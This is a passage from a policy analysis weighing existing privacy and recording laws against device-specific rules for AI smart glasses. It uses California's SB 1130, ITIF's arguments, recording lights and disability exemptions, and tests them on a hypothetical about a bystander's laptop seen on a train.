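The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argues that new rules for smart glasses are premature. In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, Ambrose (2026) writes for ITIF that cameras and smartphones once met similar criticism, and that someone with bad intentions can livestream from a phone without a warning light. All 50 states already have laws on recording conversations, and New York's courts ban photography with phones as well as glasses. Ambrose thinks lawmakers should apply the same rules to the same conduct, whatever the device.

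This argument is strong for deliberate spying. Photographing a stranger's bank card does the same harm with a phone as with glasses, and a law that punished only the use of glasses would be odd. The argument is weaker for accidental capture, because a camera on the face photographs the neighbour's laptop when the wearer asks a question, unlike a phone in a pocket. The recording laws that Ambrose cites also protect spoken words, so they do little to restrict the silent reading of text.

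HIPAA, another of Ambrose's examples, is a healthcare framework that lawmakers could adapt, but it does not currently stop the glasses company from keeping the file.

Ambrose does support one new kind of rule, a restriction on accessories that defeat the recording light. US law already restricts devices that jam GPS signals, and many states ban covers that hide licence plates from toll cameras. Policymakers could treat these accessories the same way. SB 1130 contained a ban of this kind, so the two sides are closer on tampering than the wider argument suggests.

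ITIF's larger proposal is a comprehensive federal privacy law. In a 2021 article for Morning Consult, it said such a law should establish basic consumer data rights, simplify regulation, override state laws and limit the effect on innovation. Companies would then have one set of rules instead of fifty. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, made a narrower argument in opposing SB 1130, saying that existing laws cover unlawful recording.

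### The case for rules aimed at the glasses

Supporters of SB 1130 think recording devices pose a different problem when they look like ordinary glasses. State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote the bill, said that secretly recording someone "under the guise of prescription-style glasses" has real consequences, especially when many people don't know the technology exists. Her office presented the bill as a way to hold wearable devices to the consent rules Californians already rely on elsewhere. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026) similarly found "significant gaps" in existing protections, because the glasses look like ordinary eyewear but can record people and process information in real time.

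On this view, punishing people after the event isn't enough, since most victims never find out, and the product needs a built-in warning. Android Authority's *Lawmakers push for mandatory smart glasses recording lights* notes that no national rule requires one, so a manufacturer could leave it out.

There is evidence that existing warnings fail. In a BBC investigation of men who secretly filmed women with Meta's glasses, none of the women interviewed said they had noticed the warning light, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The firm argues that privacy law will keep failing bystanders as long as it focuses on what companies disclose to buyers. That argument supports rules that protect people who aren't customers, but it doesn't show that a brighter light would be enough. The Atlantic Council, which also wants better protection for bystanders, objects that a mandatory light leaves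 them responsible for catching the wearer.

Campaigners for bans argue that if people can't detect the glasses or refuse what happens to the data, the only reliable protection is to keep the glasses out of the room or off the market. A sales ban would reduce the number of pictures taken, but it would also remove a reading aid that some blind people use all day.

### Both approaches on the train

Existing law gives the patient little protection if the train is in the US. The wearer who wanted the notice translated has probably done nothing unlawful. If the wearer later asks the assistant for the name on the laptop, the intrusion becomes deliberate, but the screen was still openly visible. The patient's remaining protections are the hospital's duties under HIPAA and, if the patient lives in California, the company's duties under state law.

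A federal privacy law could help more, depending on what ITIF's "basic consumer data rights" included. As in Europe, rights that people have to exercise themselves would rarely help the patient. A limit on what companies may collect about anyone, customer or not, could require Meta to crop out the laptop or delete its text. But if a weaker federal law overrode California's, Californian patients would lose some of their current protection.

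The device-specific measures work no better as written. Louisiana's law doesn't apply because nobody is talking. SB 1130's consent rule covered people in private areas of businesses, and an open train carriage probably isn't one. A mandatory light might prompt the employee to close the laptop, if it comes on for a single question and the employee sees it in time.

A rule suited to text would restrict what the assistant does with background writing, for example by requiring it to discard the laptop's text before sending or storing anything. Congress could put that rule in a general privacy statute, or a state could put it in a law about glasses, perhaps with a definition like Utah's. Which law contains the rule matters less to the patient than whether it protects people who are neither customers nor in the carriage.

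Exceptions for blind wearers are easier to write for this kind of rule than for a ban. SB 1130 exempted people with disabilities who use a device for daily living, and Utah's bill would let students use AI glasses under a disability accommodation plan or for medical reasons. Louisiana's act has no disability exception, but a blind passenger who only wants a notice read aloud doesn't need one. Bans in courts and restaurants are more of a problem because the Americans with Disabilities Act generally requires businesses and state courts to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled people. A venue that bans all smart glasses may therefore have to make exceptions.

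Those exceptions could apply to the wearer but not to the company, which can read the notice to a blind passenger without keeping the neighbour's file. Courthouse staff could allow glasses that read text on the device and store nothing, so that a blind visitor could read a summons.
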